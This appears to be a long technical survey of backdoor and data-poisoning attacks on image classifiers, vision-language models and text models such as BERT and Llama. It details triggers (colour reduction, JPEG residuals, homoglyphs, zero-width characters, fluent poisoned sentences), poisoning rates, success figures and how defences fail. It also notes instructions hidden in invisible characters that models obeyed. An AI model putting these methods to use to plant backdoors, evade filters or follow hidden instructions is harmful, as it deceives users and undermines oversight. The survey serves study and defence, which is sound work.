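BppAttack reduces the 256 levels of each colour to 32 by default, the number that five bits can express, and spreads them evenly from 0 to 255. Every value moves to the nearest remaining level:

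T(x) = round(x × 31/255) × 255/31

A pixel value of 142 is scaled to 142 × 31/255 = 17.26, rounded to 17, and scaled back to 17 × 255/31 = 139.8. The levels are about 8.2 apart, so no value moves by more than about 4. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, the PSNR is 40.6 dB, between the values for overwriting two bits and three bits.

Rounding can turn a smooth sky into visible bands. To prevent this, the attack uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. A flat area of 142 then becomes a mixture of 139.8 and 148.1, roughly three to one, with an average of 142. In flat areas, dithering doubles the average squared error and lowers the PSNR to about 37.6 dB, yet people find the result harder to notice. This illustrates Wang, Zhai and Ma's argument that similarity formulas do not match human vision.

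They therefore tested people instead. They mixed 25 traffic-sign images with their triggered versions, explained the attack to 40 participants, and asked them to identify the images with the trigger. The participants were wrong 49.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, compared with 5.0% for a visible patch and 30.9% for WaNet, an earlier attack that slightly warps the image.

The attacker in this scenario controls the whole training process. Wang, Zhai and Ma use that control because ordinary training has difficulty learning such a small change. It also produces a network that responds to other small disturbances as well as to the real trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to detect.

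Their remedy starts with contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for images with the same label and different features for images with different labels. They also generate adversarial examples that the network misclassifies as the target class, and use these as negative examples. The network learns to ignore adversarial disturbances and respond only to the colour reduction.

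The evidence for the second reason is better. Wang, Zhai and Ma trained one CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and one with the contrastive method, then ran Neural Cleanse on both. This detector searches for the smallest patch that would make a network assign any image to a given class, and flags the network if one class needs an unusually small patch. It flagged only the ordinary network. They don't give that network's ASR, so the comparison doesn't show how hard the trigger is to learn without the contrastive method.

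With that method, ASR was between 99.79% and 99.99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA (face photographs). Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked well with six bits or fewer but less well with seven, which changes each value by at most about one step.

Software can easily identify the poisoned images by counting the distinct values of each colour. A poisoned image has at most 32, and most photographs have many more. Wang, Zhai and Ma suggest that checking the colour depth could expose their attack. This check would have less evidence to use on MNIST, because black and white are both among the 32 levels, so rounding changes only the grey edges of the strokes.

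### Compression, and people who set it off by accident

Lossy compression also leaves rounding errors, and *Everyone Can Attack* uses these as the trigger. The attacker saves some training images as JPEGs, changes their labels to the target class and puts them back in the training set. The attack requires no knowledge of machine learning and no access to the training process.

With 1% of the training set poisoned, the paper reports an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 96% on CIFAR-10, and ASRs of 99% on GTSRB and 88% on MNIST. Poisoning 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or about 50 images, still gave an ASR close to 100% when the attacker compressed the images more heavily, to quality 30. The attack also worked without false labels. Compressing 10% of the images in the target class to quality 30, which is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, gave an ASR of nearly 100%.

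So ordinary training can learn a whole-image trigger, at least when the change is large enough. The paper shows larger residuals than the rival methods WaNet and LIRA, and gives no PSNR or structural similarity for its images. It calls the trigger stealthy mainly because compression formats are designed to discard what people don't notice.

This trigger is something that people do every day for innocent reasons. Phones, websites and messaging services compress pictures, and someone who has never heard of the backdoor may set it off by uploading a photograph. The attacker need not even have chosen the same format:

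| Dataset | Trained on JPEG, triggered with WebP | Trained on WebP, triggered with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41% | 92% |
| GTSRB | 97% | 100% |
| CelebA | 42% | 86% |

WebP is newer than JPEG and leaves smaller compression errors. A network that has learned to detect these errors also responds to JPEG's larger ones, so an attacker who picked WebP because it was less common would have planted a backdoor that many ordinary JPEGs activate.

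This makes the attack less practical than its ASR suggests. The images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB have no lossy compression, so clean accuracy on them doesn't show how the model treats ordinary JPEGs. In a service that receives mostly JPEGs, the model would give the attacker's answer to many ordinary users, and its owner would soon notice. Evaluating such a trigger also requires measuring how often innocent inputs activate it, which neither ASR nor clean accuracy does.

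The CelebA photographs were already JPEGs, so the trigger was a second round of compression. The network still reached an ASR of 100% with 80% clean accuracy, so a single compression evidently need not activate the backdoor. This would help the attacker avoid some accidental activation, but it would remain likely because many services recompress uploaded images.

Because the trigger involves no secret, a defender can also test for it easily, by compressing some clean test images at several quality settings and checking whether the model starts to favour one class. The same test with colour reduction instead of compression should reveal BppAttack, provided the defender tries a number of colour levels similar to the attacker's.

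### A different residual for every image

A defender cannot run this kind of test if the transformation itself is secret. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues use a neural network as the transformation. This encoder takes a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and produces a picture that looks similar. They train it together with a decoder that recovers the string from the new picture. The training penalises visible changes and errors in the recovered string, so the encoder learns to hide the string using changes that depend on the picture.

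The attacker then needs only the encoder, which adds a different residual to each poisoned image. A classifier trained on those images in the ordinary way learns to associate the encoder's traces with the target class. Training the encoder took about seven and a half hours for 200 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. Encoding each image then took 0.2 seconds.

With 10% of the training set poisoned, ASR was 99.5% on ImageNet and 100% on photographs of 100 celebrities. Clean accuracy was 85.5% and 96.5%, compared with 85.8% and 97.3% for networks without the backdoor. Poisoning 2% of the training set was enough for an ASR above 95% on both datasets.

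The word "invisible" in the title is doubtful. The PSNR was 27.2 dB on ImageNet and 28.7 dB on the face images, below the range that Luo and colleagues call minor distortion. A plainly visible white square had a PSNR of 25.6 dB on both. Li, Li and colleagues judge that their pictures still look natural, but the *BppAttack* paper, which presents a competing method, describes an unnatural "black fog" in them.

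Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether each residual works only on its own image by adding the residual computed for one picture to another. ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on the faces. The residuals differ from face to face, but the network had learned to respond to something they have in common. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that this is because faces are so alike.

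A trigger can therefore be "sample-specific" by the paper's definition, which requires only that the residuals differ, even though one residual works on nearly every image. The backdoored networks also gave the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time when the encoder was applied to random noise, which suggests that what they detect doesn't depend much on the image showing anything recognisable.

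*BppAttack* includes a stricter requirement in its definition, that a residual should fail on any other image, but reports no test of it.

### The same faint pattern in every image

A trigger can also be a pattern that covers the whole picture and is the same in every image. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) used a faint chessboard pattern that brightened one of every two adjacent pixels. According to the paper, such a pattern needs a smaller overall change than one confined to a few pixels.

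*Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the chessboard with a random pattern. A cryptographically secure random number generator sets each small block of pixels in the pattern to +m or −m, separately for each colour. The attacker makes the pattern mirror-symmetric so that it survives when the image is flipped. The same pattern is then added to every poisoned image, leaving a narrow margin unchanged.

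A simple calculation in the paper explains how a network can detect so weak a signal. Suppose a detector multiplies each pixel value by the sign of the pattern at that place and adds up the results. The trigger contributes m at each of M places, so it raises the total by M × m. The picture's own values are multiplied by random signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of M. The signal therefore stands out from the picture in proportion to

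m × √(M / C)

where C is the average squared pixel value, about 21,700 if all levels are equally common. An image with four times as many pixels needs only half the change.

A version of this formula that accounts for the repeated blocks gives a smallest workable m of 2.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.12 for Belgian traffic signs 224 pixels wide. The experiments used 4 and 3, respectively. The formula treats neighbouring pixels as independent, but in real pictures they are not. A change of 0.12 would also disappear in an ordinary image file, because the software rounds pixel values to whole numbers.

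With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, five random patterns reached attack success rates (ASRs) of 95.3% to 97.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Even with m = 1, the ASR was 92.5%. The moving patch of Luo and colleagues failed with a change of up to 3 steps, but each of these patterns stays in the same place.

For m = 4 on CIFAR-10, structural similarity was 0.979 and LPIPS 0.003. The paper's scores for individual MNIST digits are less reliable. Several match, to six decimal places, its scores for other attacks on a traffic sign, which looks like a copying error. Elsewhere the paper gives a structural similarity of 0.864 for MNIST, so the pattern is probably easier to see on MNIST's plain backgrounds.

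The main difference from the encoder attack is that a defender with enough of the poisoned images can reveal the pattern by averaging them. The pictures blur into a smooth grey and the pattern remains. Averaging images altered only by colour reduction or compression leaves nothing as distinct.

| Trigger | Dataset | Poisoning rate (whole training set) | ASR | Clean accuracy (without backdoor) | Similarity to the clean image |
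|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reduction | CIFAR-10 | Not comparable; attacker runs the training | 99.91% | 94.54% (94.88%) | No score; viewers wrong 49.4% of the time on traffic signs |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 96% (not given) | No score |
| Trained encoder | ImageNet, 200 classes | 10% | 99.5% | 85.5% (85.8%) | PSNR 27.2 dB |
| Dispersed pattern, m = 4 | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 95.3% | 87.1% (89.5%) | Structural similarity 0.979, LPIPS 0.003 |

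For colour reduction, the attacker chooses what share of training uses triggered images. Wang, Zhai and Ma varied this share from 2.5% to 30% and found no effect on clean accuracy, but the attack success rate was low at the low end of that range.

### Defences built for patches

All four papers tested STRIP, Neural Cleanse and pruning, which deletes neurons that clean images seldom activate. Each also tested a defence that maps which parts of the image most influenced the model's answer. The colour reduction and compression papers tested Grad-CAM, the encoder paper tested SentiNet, and the dispersed-pattern paper tested Februus.

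Three of the papers also tested their attacks against Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers among the images' internal features. BppAttack added tests against Universal Litmus Patterns and Neural Attention Distillation, the encoder attack paper added DF-TND, and the dispersed-pattern paper added Activation Clustering, ABS and a smoothing filter.

Each paper concludes that its attack withstood the defences, but much of this was predictable. A map of influential regions helps to find a small patch, but shows nothing unusual when the trigger covers the whole image. Neural Cleanse also looks for a small patch. In the compression experiments on GTSRB, it gave the clean network an anomaly score of 2.31 and the backdoored one 1.31. The alarm threshold was 2, so it flagged the clean network and missed the backdoored one.

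One of the encoder's residuals for faces worked on 98.1% of other faces, so a shared trigger did exist, yet Neural Cleanse produced only meaningless shapes. The usual explanation does not fully explain this failure. Li, Li and colleagues say that existing defences fail because they assume a trigger shared by all images. The size of the trigger may matter as much as its variation from image to image.

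Some claims of robustness also rest on models whose clean accuracy the defence had sharply reduced, as Luo and colleagues' D-BR result did. After Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains a suspect network with the help of a cleaned copy, BppAttack's ASR was low on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but clean accuracy had dropped to 39% and 14%. For the dispersed pattern, smoothing over three pixels left an ASR of 99.7% on CIFAR-10 but a clean accuracy of only 22.1%. The MNIST result is better evidence, because clean accuracy was still 89.6% and ASR 96.2% after smoothing over five pixels.

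### From labels to sentences

A backdoor in a classifier can only make it output one label from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question or instruction and writes text, so a backdoor in it can do more.

Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, apply a whole-image trigger to three such models. The attack splits a picture into waves of different widths, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The phases preserve most of the picture's layout, so the attack leaves them unchanged and mixes in some of the amplitudes of a second picture, 15% by default. The payload is text chosen in advance, which the model inserts into an otherwise sensible caption.

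The attack poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning data. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 98.4% to 99.8% on Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs, and 54.5% to 89.3% on the more varied COCO set. The paper describes the trigger as imperceptible, but at the default strength the poisoned images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of only 27.7 dB. Restricting the change to fine detail raised the PSNR to 47.7 dB but reduced ASR to between 0.4% and 3.2%, so the backdoor depended on the broad, more visible waves.

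The defences had mixed success. On Flickr8k, JPEG compression lowered ASR against BLIP-2 from 99.6% to 64.0%, and blurring lowered ASR against LLaVA from 98.4% to 8.5%. Spectral Signatures did no better than chance on two of the three models. Beatrix, which examines correlations in a model's internal activity, separated triggered from clean images almost perfectly on BLIP-2 but barely did so on LLaVA.

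The attacker in *FreqDoor* still has to choose the text before training. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) removes that restriction. Its attacker poisons the training data once and can later make the model produce captions that were not in that data.

To do this, they paste a small second picture into the top left-hand corner of the image in each poisoned example and replace the caption with a description of the small picture. Because the pasted picture keeps changing, the model cannot memorise a single trigger and answer, so it learns to describe whatever picture is in the corner and ignore the rest of the image.

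A pasted picture is easy to see, so the attacker replaces it with faint noise when using the backdoor. The attacker chooses a full caption, such as one describing a pig asleep on gravel, and finds or generates a picture that matches it. The attacker then computes noise for which a publicly available vision network produces nearly the same internal features as for that picture. When this noise is added to the corner of an unrelated photograph, the model writes something close to the chosen caption. The noise covers only about 8% of the photograph, so this trigger is local, unlike the others in this section.

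Lin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if software rated the output and the chosen caption as similar enough in meaning. The captions in this test were new to the poisoned models:

| Trigger in the corner (Flickr8k photographs) | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible pasted picture | 92.0% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| Noise of at most 8 steps out of 255 | 69.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% |
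| Noise of at most 16 steps out of 255 | 86.0% | 77.7% | 82.3% |

Given only the small picture, LLaVA-1.6 produced a description that passed the same test just 90.0% of the time, so the stronger noise came close to the practical limit. The stronger noise had an ASR of 90.6% on captions used in the poisoning, not much higher than on new ones. Two earlier attacks that tie each trigger to a fixed text scored 0% on new captions. On GQA, a test of questions about pictures, the poisoned LLaVA-1.6 scored about the same as a clean one (60.5 against 60.2).

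A clean model given the stronger noise produced the target caption only 1.7% of the time, so the noise is not simply an adversarial example.

The noise works better if the attacker first blurs the corner slightly. In a test with one fixed caption and the weaker noise, blurring raised ASR from 42.3% to 92.2%. The 86.0% figure appears to include this step. However, a viewer might notice the blurred corner even without seeing the noise.

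Lin and colleagues tested three defences that alter the input: shrinking and padding it, flipping it, and amplifying its pixel values. All three reduced a *BadNets* trigger's ASR to zero, but noise triggers computed to withstand transformations kept an ASR between 85.7% and 93.5%. The first noise triggers, made without this step, were sensitive to such changes. Neural Attention Distillation reduced the ASR of the visible pasted picture only from 92.0% to 89.3%. Hidden State Forensics, a detector of abnormal internal activity, caught at most 7.5% of attacks after training on simpler backdoors. The paper argues that Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse cannot work without a fixed target, but gives no detection rates for them.

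This attack is easiest to catch in the training data. Every poisoned example has a visible picture pasted into it and a caption that describes the wrong scene, so a person reviewing the data could spot one at a glance. Lin and colleagues leave ways of hiding these examples to future work.

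## Invisible characters, look-alike letters and signals spread over ordinary words

An attacker can hide a trigger in a picture's lowest bits because every pixel value can change slightly, but text has no equally small changes. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "not", which one extra letter turns into "knot". Attackers on text models have therefore used invisible characters or look-alike letters. More recently, they have written poisoned sentences that use only ordinary characters and do not contain the trigger.

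### From glyph to token

A reader sees text as glyphs, the shapes on the screen. The computer stores it as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard gives to characters, written as U+ followed by a number in base 16. A tokeniser then converts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the language model receives only the tokens' numbers.

Two texts with the same glyphs can have different code points. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, list three letters that look alike: the Latin o (U+006F), the Cyrillic o (U+043E) and the Greek o (U+03BF). Suppose someone replaces the o in "boat" with the Cyrillic letter:

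| Form of the text | "boat" with a Latin o | "boat" with a Cyrillic o |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | boat | Looks the same in most fonts |
| Code point of the second letter | U+006F | U+043E |
| Bytes that store the second letter | 6F | D0 BE |
| Tokens, older word-based tokeniser | The word "boat" | One "unknown" token |
| Tokens, byte-based tokeniser | Usually one token, "boat" | Several, for example "b", the Cyrillic o and "at" |

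A proofreader will find nothing wrong with a sentence that contains look-alike letters, but the model receives different token IDs from those for the ordinary letters. Invisible characters also change the model's input without changing what a reader sees. The zero-width space (U+200B), for example, has a code point but no glyph, and many tokenisers pass it on to the model.

### Turning a word into an unknown one

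Chen and colleagues used 24 zero-width Unicode characters and 31 control characters as possible triggers. Control characters date from the era of teleprinters, when BEL, for example, rang a bell. The attacker inserts one or more trigger characters into a word of a review and changes the review's label to the target class.

The tokenisers in these experiments had a fixed vocabulary that did not include words with invisible characters inside them, so they replaced each such word with a single token meaning "unknown". The model therefore learned to associate an unknown word in a certain place with the target label, without learning which invisible character the attacker had used.

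With the trigger in the last word, ASR was 99.9% on IMDB film reviews, 99.3% on Amazon reviews and 100% on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points on IMDB and Amazon and rose by 1.5 points on SST-5. But Chen and colleagues had added a poisoned copy of every training example, so half of the training set was poisoned. They later found that adding poisoned copies of 3% of the original SST-5 examples was enough for an ASR of at least 90%.

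Ordinary misspellings worked nearly as well as invisible characters, with ASRs of 98.9% on IMDB and 92.3% on Amazon, as expected if the backdoor responds mainly to the "unknown" token. An honest user could therefore activate it with a rare surname or a typing error in the right place. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so this cannot have happened often in the test data.

Human ratings and software scores differed on how much the triggers changed the text. Ten paid workers compared original and altered reviews and rated the invisible characters best at preserving the meaning of all the triggers tested. A language model that scores similarity gave its lowest scores to the triggers made by editing characters. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model could not match the altered words to any meaning.

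### Look-alike letters

*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that replaces letters with look-alikes instead of adding characters. The attack takes its substitutes from a list that the Unicode Consortium publishes to help software detect forged names. The substitutes for the letter e include a Cyrillic letter and the sign that marks estimated quantities on European packaging.

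The researchers tested the attack on BERT, a widely used language model from Google. BERT's tokeniser can split an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, so a misspelling often produces no "unknown" token. But if the tokeniser has no piece for one of the letters, it replaces the whole word with the "unknown" token.

The first task was detecting abusive comments, and the attack aimed to have them labeled as harmless. With 3% of the training set poisoned and the trigger at the start of the comment, the attack succeeded 83.70% of the time when one letter was replaced and 98.65% of the time when three were, possibly because BERT's vocabulary includes some of the look-alike letters, so a single replacement does not always make a word unknown. With three letters replaced, poisoning 87 comments, or 0.3% of the training set, was enough for a success rate of 97.91%.

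The second task was translation from English to French. When the first three letters of a sentence were look-alikes, the backdoored model translated the sentence correctly but put an invented line about an election website in front of it. ASR was close to 100% with a poisoning rate of 0.05%. The training set had 40.8 million sentence pairs, so the attacker had to plant about 20,000 of them.

The backdoor in the translation model also depended on the trigger's position. With three replacements, ASR was 99.8% at the start of a sentence, 35.6% in random places and 5.7% at the end. A defender who tests for such a backdoor by putting odd letters in the wrong place could therefore miss it.

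In the third task, answering questions about a passage, adding 27 poisoned examples to a training set of about 92,000 gave an ASR of 91.12%. The payload was a fixed sentence that the attacker had also inserted into the passage, so the model only had to select it. The attacker must therefore control the passage as well as the question.

### Tokenisers that can represent every character

Most large language models now use tokenisers that need no "unknown" token. Computers usually store Unicode text as UTF-8, which uses one byte for a Latin o, two for a Cyrillic o and three for a zero-width space. A byte-based tokeniser starts with a vocabulary of all 256 possible bytes and adds tokens for sequences that occur often in its training text. It can represent any character as bytes, including characters that did not appear in that text.

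This removes the mechanism behind the older attacks but does not protect the model. Two different invisible characters used to look the same to the model but now become different tokens. An attacker can therefore tie a backdoor to one particular character, and a misspelling or a rare surname will no longer trigger it by accident. The success rates reported by Chen and by Li, Liu and their colleagues do not carry over directly, because their models learned a different signal.

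Some tokenisers and services delete or replace unusual characters before the text reaches the model, so a given character may not get through. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) provides evidence that many do. Graves used invisible characters to hide instructions in trivia questions and sent the questions to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the prompt mentioned the hidden code points and the model could run Python, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction hidden in tag characters, an invisible copy of the ASCII alphabet. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those hidden in zero-width characters.

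Graves tested prompt injection in models without a known backdoor. With no hints and no tools, the models followed at most 1.1% of the hidden instructions. GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions written in tag characters, and the experiment can't show whether the characters were missing from its input or the model failed to decode them.

### A Cyrillic letter that changes the picture

Struppek and colleagues planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. Its text encoder, a separate model, turns the prompt into numbers that guide the picture. The attacker downloads this encoder, fine-tunes it and offers the altered version online, perhaps at an address that closely resembles the original's.

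The fine-tuning aims to keep the altered encoder's output close to the original encoder's on ordinary prompts. When a prompt contains the trigger, the altered encoder should instead produce the output the original would give for a prompt the attacker chose. In the paper's main example, a prompt asks for boats on a lake, and replacing a Latin o with a Cyrillic one produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley instead. A second version of the attack keeps the subject but changes an attribute, for example by making the picture black and white.

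Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. The researchers also planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character, and the pictures still followed the attacker's prompts. If the tokeniser had replaced every unusual letter with the same "unknown" token, the encoder could not have told the triggers apart.

*Rickrolling the Artist* doesn't report an attack success rate, because a picture can partly match the attacker's prompt. Instead, it measures how closely the encoder's output and the pictures each match the target. In some examples, replacing one letter left traces of the original prompt, so the attacker had to replace more letters.

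The victim also has to enter a prompt that contains the trigger. Few people who write in English type a Cyrillic o, so Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a tool that improves prompts and secretly inserts the letter. People who write in Russian type the letter all the time, so they might well set off the backdoor by accident, unless the tokeniser usually merges it with its neighbours.

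### A visible patch that produces invisible text

An invisible character can also be the payload. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) backdoored optical character recognition (OCR) software, which extracts text from scanned pages. The trigger is a small visible patch on or beside a letter "a". The backdoored software reads the letter correctly but adds a zero-width character after it.

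A person checking the extracted text sees no error, but another program that processes it may fail. Conti and colleagues cite earlier work in which invisible characters made Google Translate render "I wanna kill you" as the Italian for "I love you".

They trained 60 OCR models on images of lines from Shakespeare and report success of about 90% at high poisoning rates. That figure needs care, because it is an average of two scores:

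success = (T + (100 − E)) / 2

Here T is the percentage of triggers the software recognised, and E is its error rate on the visible letters. A model with no backdoor has a T of 0 and an E near 0, so it scores about 50%. A score of 90% means that T = 80 + E, so if the software made no errors on the visible letters, it produced the invisible character for only 80% of the triggers.

The poisoning rates were also very high. The paper's conclusion gives a success rate above 80% with 40% of the training set poisoned, and 90% with more than 60%. The experiments tested rates of 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, so both statements must be estimates between measured points. Conti and colleagues argue that an attacker can use such high rates because the visible text stays correct. But at the 50% rate, anyone who looked at the training images would see coloured or grey patches on half of them.

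### What normalisation changes

Unicode often has several ways to store what a reader would consider the same text. The letter é, for example, can be one code point or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form, and programmers sometimes expect it to remove hidden characters as well.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, which differ in two respects. NFC and NFD merge only characters that should always look and behave alike. NFKC and NFKD also merge characters that differ in appearance, such as a full-width letter and a normal one. The forms ending in C then combine letters with their accents where they can, and those ending in D keep them separate. For hidden triggers, the important difference is between NFC and NFKC:

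| Character | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width Latin o (U+FF4F) | Unchanged | Latin o |
| Mathematical Fraktur n (U+1D52B) | Unchanged | Latin n |
| No-break space (U+00A0) | Unchanged | Ordinary space |
| Cyrillic o (U+043E), Greek o (U+03BF) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero-width space, non-joiner and joiner (U+200B to U+200D) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Word joiner (U+2060), soft hyphen (U+00AD) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
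| Variation selectors (U+FE00 to U+FE0F) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Tag characters (U+E0020 to U+E007F) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| ASCII control characters, such as BEL (U+0007) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

None of the four Unicode normalization forms removes the zero-width characters in *BadNL* or the Cyrillic o in *Rickrolling the Artist*. The control characters remain because these forms don't change ASCII characters.

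Normalisation defeats some triggers. Li, Liu and colleagues illustrate their translation attack with the word "Unfortunately", whose first three letters are a mathematical bold italic U, a Fraktur n and a monospaced f. NFKC removes this trigger by turning all three into ordinary letters. A trigger that used Cyrillic or Greek letters from the same list would remain.

NFKC also damages legitimate text. It removes superscript formatting, so 2⁵ becomes 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text because they can erase distinctions that affect meaning. Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* notes that normalisation cannot remove every alternative way to write something.

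### Deleting characters, and who needs them

An allow-list is stricter. The defender lists the characters a service accepts and deletes or rejects the rest. A service that handles only English could accept unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation, spaces and line breaks. That would block every odd character in this section, even those nobody had thought of as triggers. It would also block accented names, most mathematical notation, every emoji and text in almost every other language.

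A defender might instead delete only the invisible characters, but some writing systems depend on them:

- Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside words. In the verb "mikhāham" ("I want"), it keeps the prefix from joining the stem, and without it the word is misspelled.
- Several scripts of South Asia use joiners to control how consonants combine. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner.
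- Khmer has no spaces between words, and writers can use the zero-width space to show where a line may break.
- Many emoji consist of several others held together by joiners. Without its joiner, a woman astronaut becomes a woman followed by a rocket.

Graves recommends removing tag characters but warns against stripping every zero-width character, because Indic scripts and emoji use some of them. Removing tag characters also has a small drawback, since the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain them and become a plain black flag without them.

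Graves suggests looking for the patterns that encode hidden messages. That makes sense against hidden instructions, which need many characters. In one of the tested codes, a twelve-letter instruction takes 96 zero-width characters. A backdoor trigger carries no message and may need only one character, so such a filter could miss it. A better rule for backdoors would depend on the neighbouring characters. A filter could keep a joiner between two Sinhala letters or two emoji and delete it between two Latin letters, where English doesn't need it.

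### Checking for mixed alphabets

Look-alike letters need a different test, because they are ordinary letters in their own languages. A mixed-script check flags a word that combines letters from more than one writing system. It flags "boat" spelled with a Cyrillic o, but not an ordinary Russian word. According to UnicodeFYI's *Mixed-Script Detection*, web browsers use such checks to expose deceptive addresses.

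The Unicode Consortium distinguishes three kinds of look-alikes, and a check for mixed scripts within a word catches only one of them. It misses look-alikes from the same script, such as a small l and a capital I, and words made entirely of look-alikes from another script. The Cyrillic letters с, о and р together look like the English word "cop", but the word passes because every letter is Cyrillic. Checking whole sentences would catch it, but would also flag every English sentence that quotes a Russian word.

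Unicode's table of look-alikes can help with such words. paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* counts 6,565 characters in the table. Software uses it to convert two strings to a common form and check whether they match. This works well for user names, because a site can compare a new name with those it already has, but a sentence in a training set has no original to compare with. Converting all text to the common form would remove many look-alikes, but it would also scramble Russian and Greek. A defender could instead convert only the words that mix scripts, or convert suspicious words and look them up in an English dictionary.

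Some legitimate text mixes scripts too. For example, scientists write "μm" for micrometre with a Greek letter and a Latin one. Unicode also has a micro sign that belongs to no script, but NFKC turns it into the Greek letter, so normalising text before checking for mixed scripts can create false alarms.

Li, Liu and colleagues accept that a check for misspelled words would filter out their look-alike letters, so they also developed a trigger made of normal characters. The attacker lets a language model write the end of a comment, and the backdoored classifier learns to recognise the machine's style. With a generator based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 3% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 97%. The test sentences covered topics that did not appear in the poisoned ones, which suggests that the classifier had learned the style rather than the subject. Machine-written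 text is much more common now than it was in 2021, so a trigger of this kind might go off constantly unless it depended on the habits of one particular generator.

### Leaving the trigger out of the training data

All the text attacks so far put the trigger in the poisoned examples, so a defender who knows or guesses the trigger can search for it. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which the trigger is an ordinary phrase, such as the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", and none of its tokens appears in the poisoned examples. The attacker wants the trained model to classify any review containing the phrase as positive.

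This is possible because training on one sentence also changes how a model responds to others. If a sentence without the name moves the model's weights in much the same direction as a sentence with it, the model can learn to associate the name with the target label. Saha and colleagues' poisoned pictures, which never show the trigger patch, rely on a similar effect. Attackers targeting code-writing models have likewise left parts of the payload out of poisoned files.

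Wallace and colleagues added 50 poisoned examples to a training set of about 67,000 film-review sentences and phrases, less than 0.1% of the data, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on the result. The attack success rate for the film title was 49% when the poisoned examples left the title out and 100% when they included it. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points from 94.8%.

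The attack was weaker on models that write text. With 150 poisoned examples among some 50,000 online comments, a model wrote something negative about the "Apple iPhone" in nearly 20% of attempts. To make a translation model turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee", the researchers had to relax their rule and let the poisoned examples share one word with the trigger.

An attacker may not need a high success rate here, because people unaware of the attack supply the trigger. If a company uses the model to measure opinion of a film, it will process thousands of real reviews that mention the title, and misclassifying half of the negative ones would badly distort the result.

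Many of the poisoned sentences are ungrammatical, which makes the attack easier to detect. A filter that measures how predictable a text is to a language model can find some of them. Wallace and colleagues report that their detection methods easily found about half of the poisoned examples, but that finding 90% required inspecting a large part of the training set.

### Fluent sentences that carry the effect together

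*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) addresses that weakness. Its poisoned sentences also omit the trigger, but they consist of dictionary words and read about as smoothly as the clean data. According to the paper, the effect comes from the exact combination and order of the words, not from any single word.

Xue and colleagues tested 18 models with between 120 million and 14 billion parameters. In most experiments, the models judged the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2, about 67,000 training examples) or detected offensive language (OLID, about 13,000). The triggers were 20 names and stock phrases. Each attack added 50 poisoned examples, which made up 0.07% of the resulting sentiment training set or 0.38% of the offensive-language set.

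To measure how well the attack survived filtering, they ran five automatic filters over the training data, deleted every poisoned example that any filter flagged, and trained a new model on what remained. The filters had help that a real defender would lack. They used a model of the same type as the victim's, and wrongly flagging clean examples cost nothing. The table gives ASR before and after filtering:

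| Model, task and trigger | Trigger left in the poisoned examples | Method of Wallace and colleagues | SteganoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, sentiment, "James Bond" | 97.3% → 14.6% | 73.2% → 15.6% | 93.5% → 88.1% |
| BERT, sentiment, "Michael Jackson" | 94.3% → 42.1% | 69.5% → 18.3% | 90.5% → 68.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentiment, "Tom and Jerry" | 97.2% → 5.6% | 53.4% → 43.5% | 87.2% → 71.5% |
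| Qwen3-14B, offensive language, "needs more experiments" | Over 99% → 9.5% | 70.1% → 43.2% | 95.3% → 95.2% |

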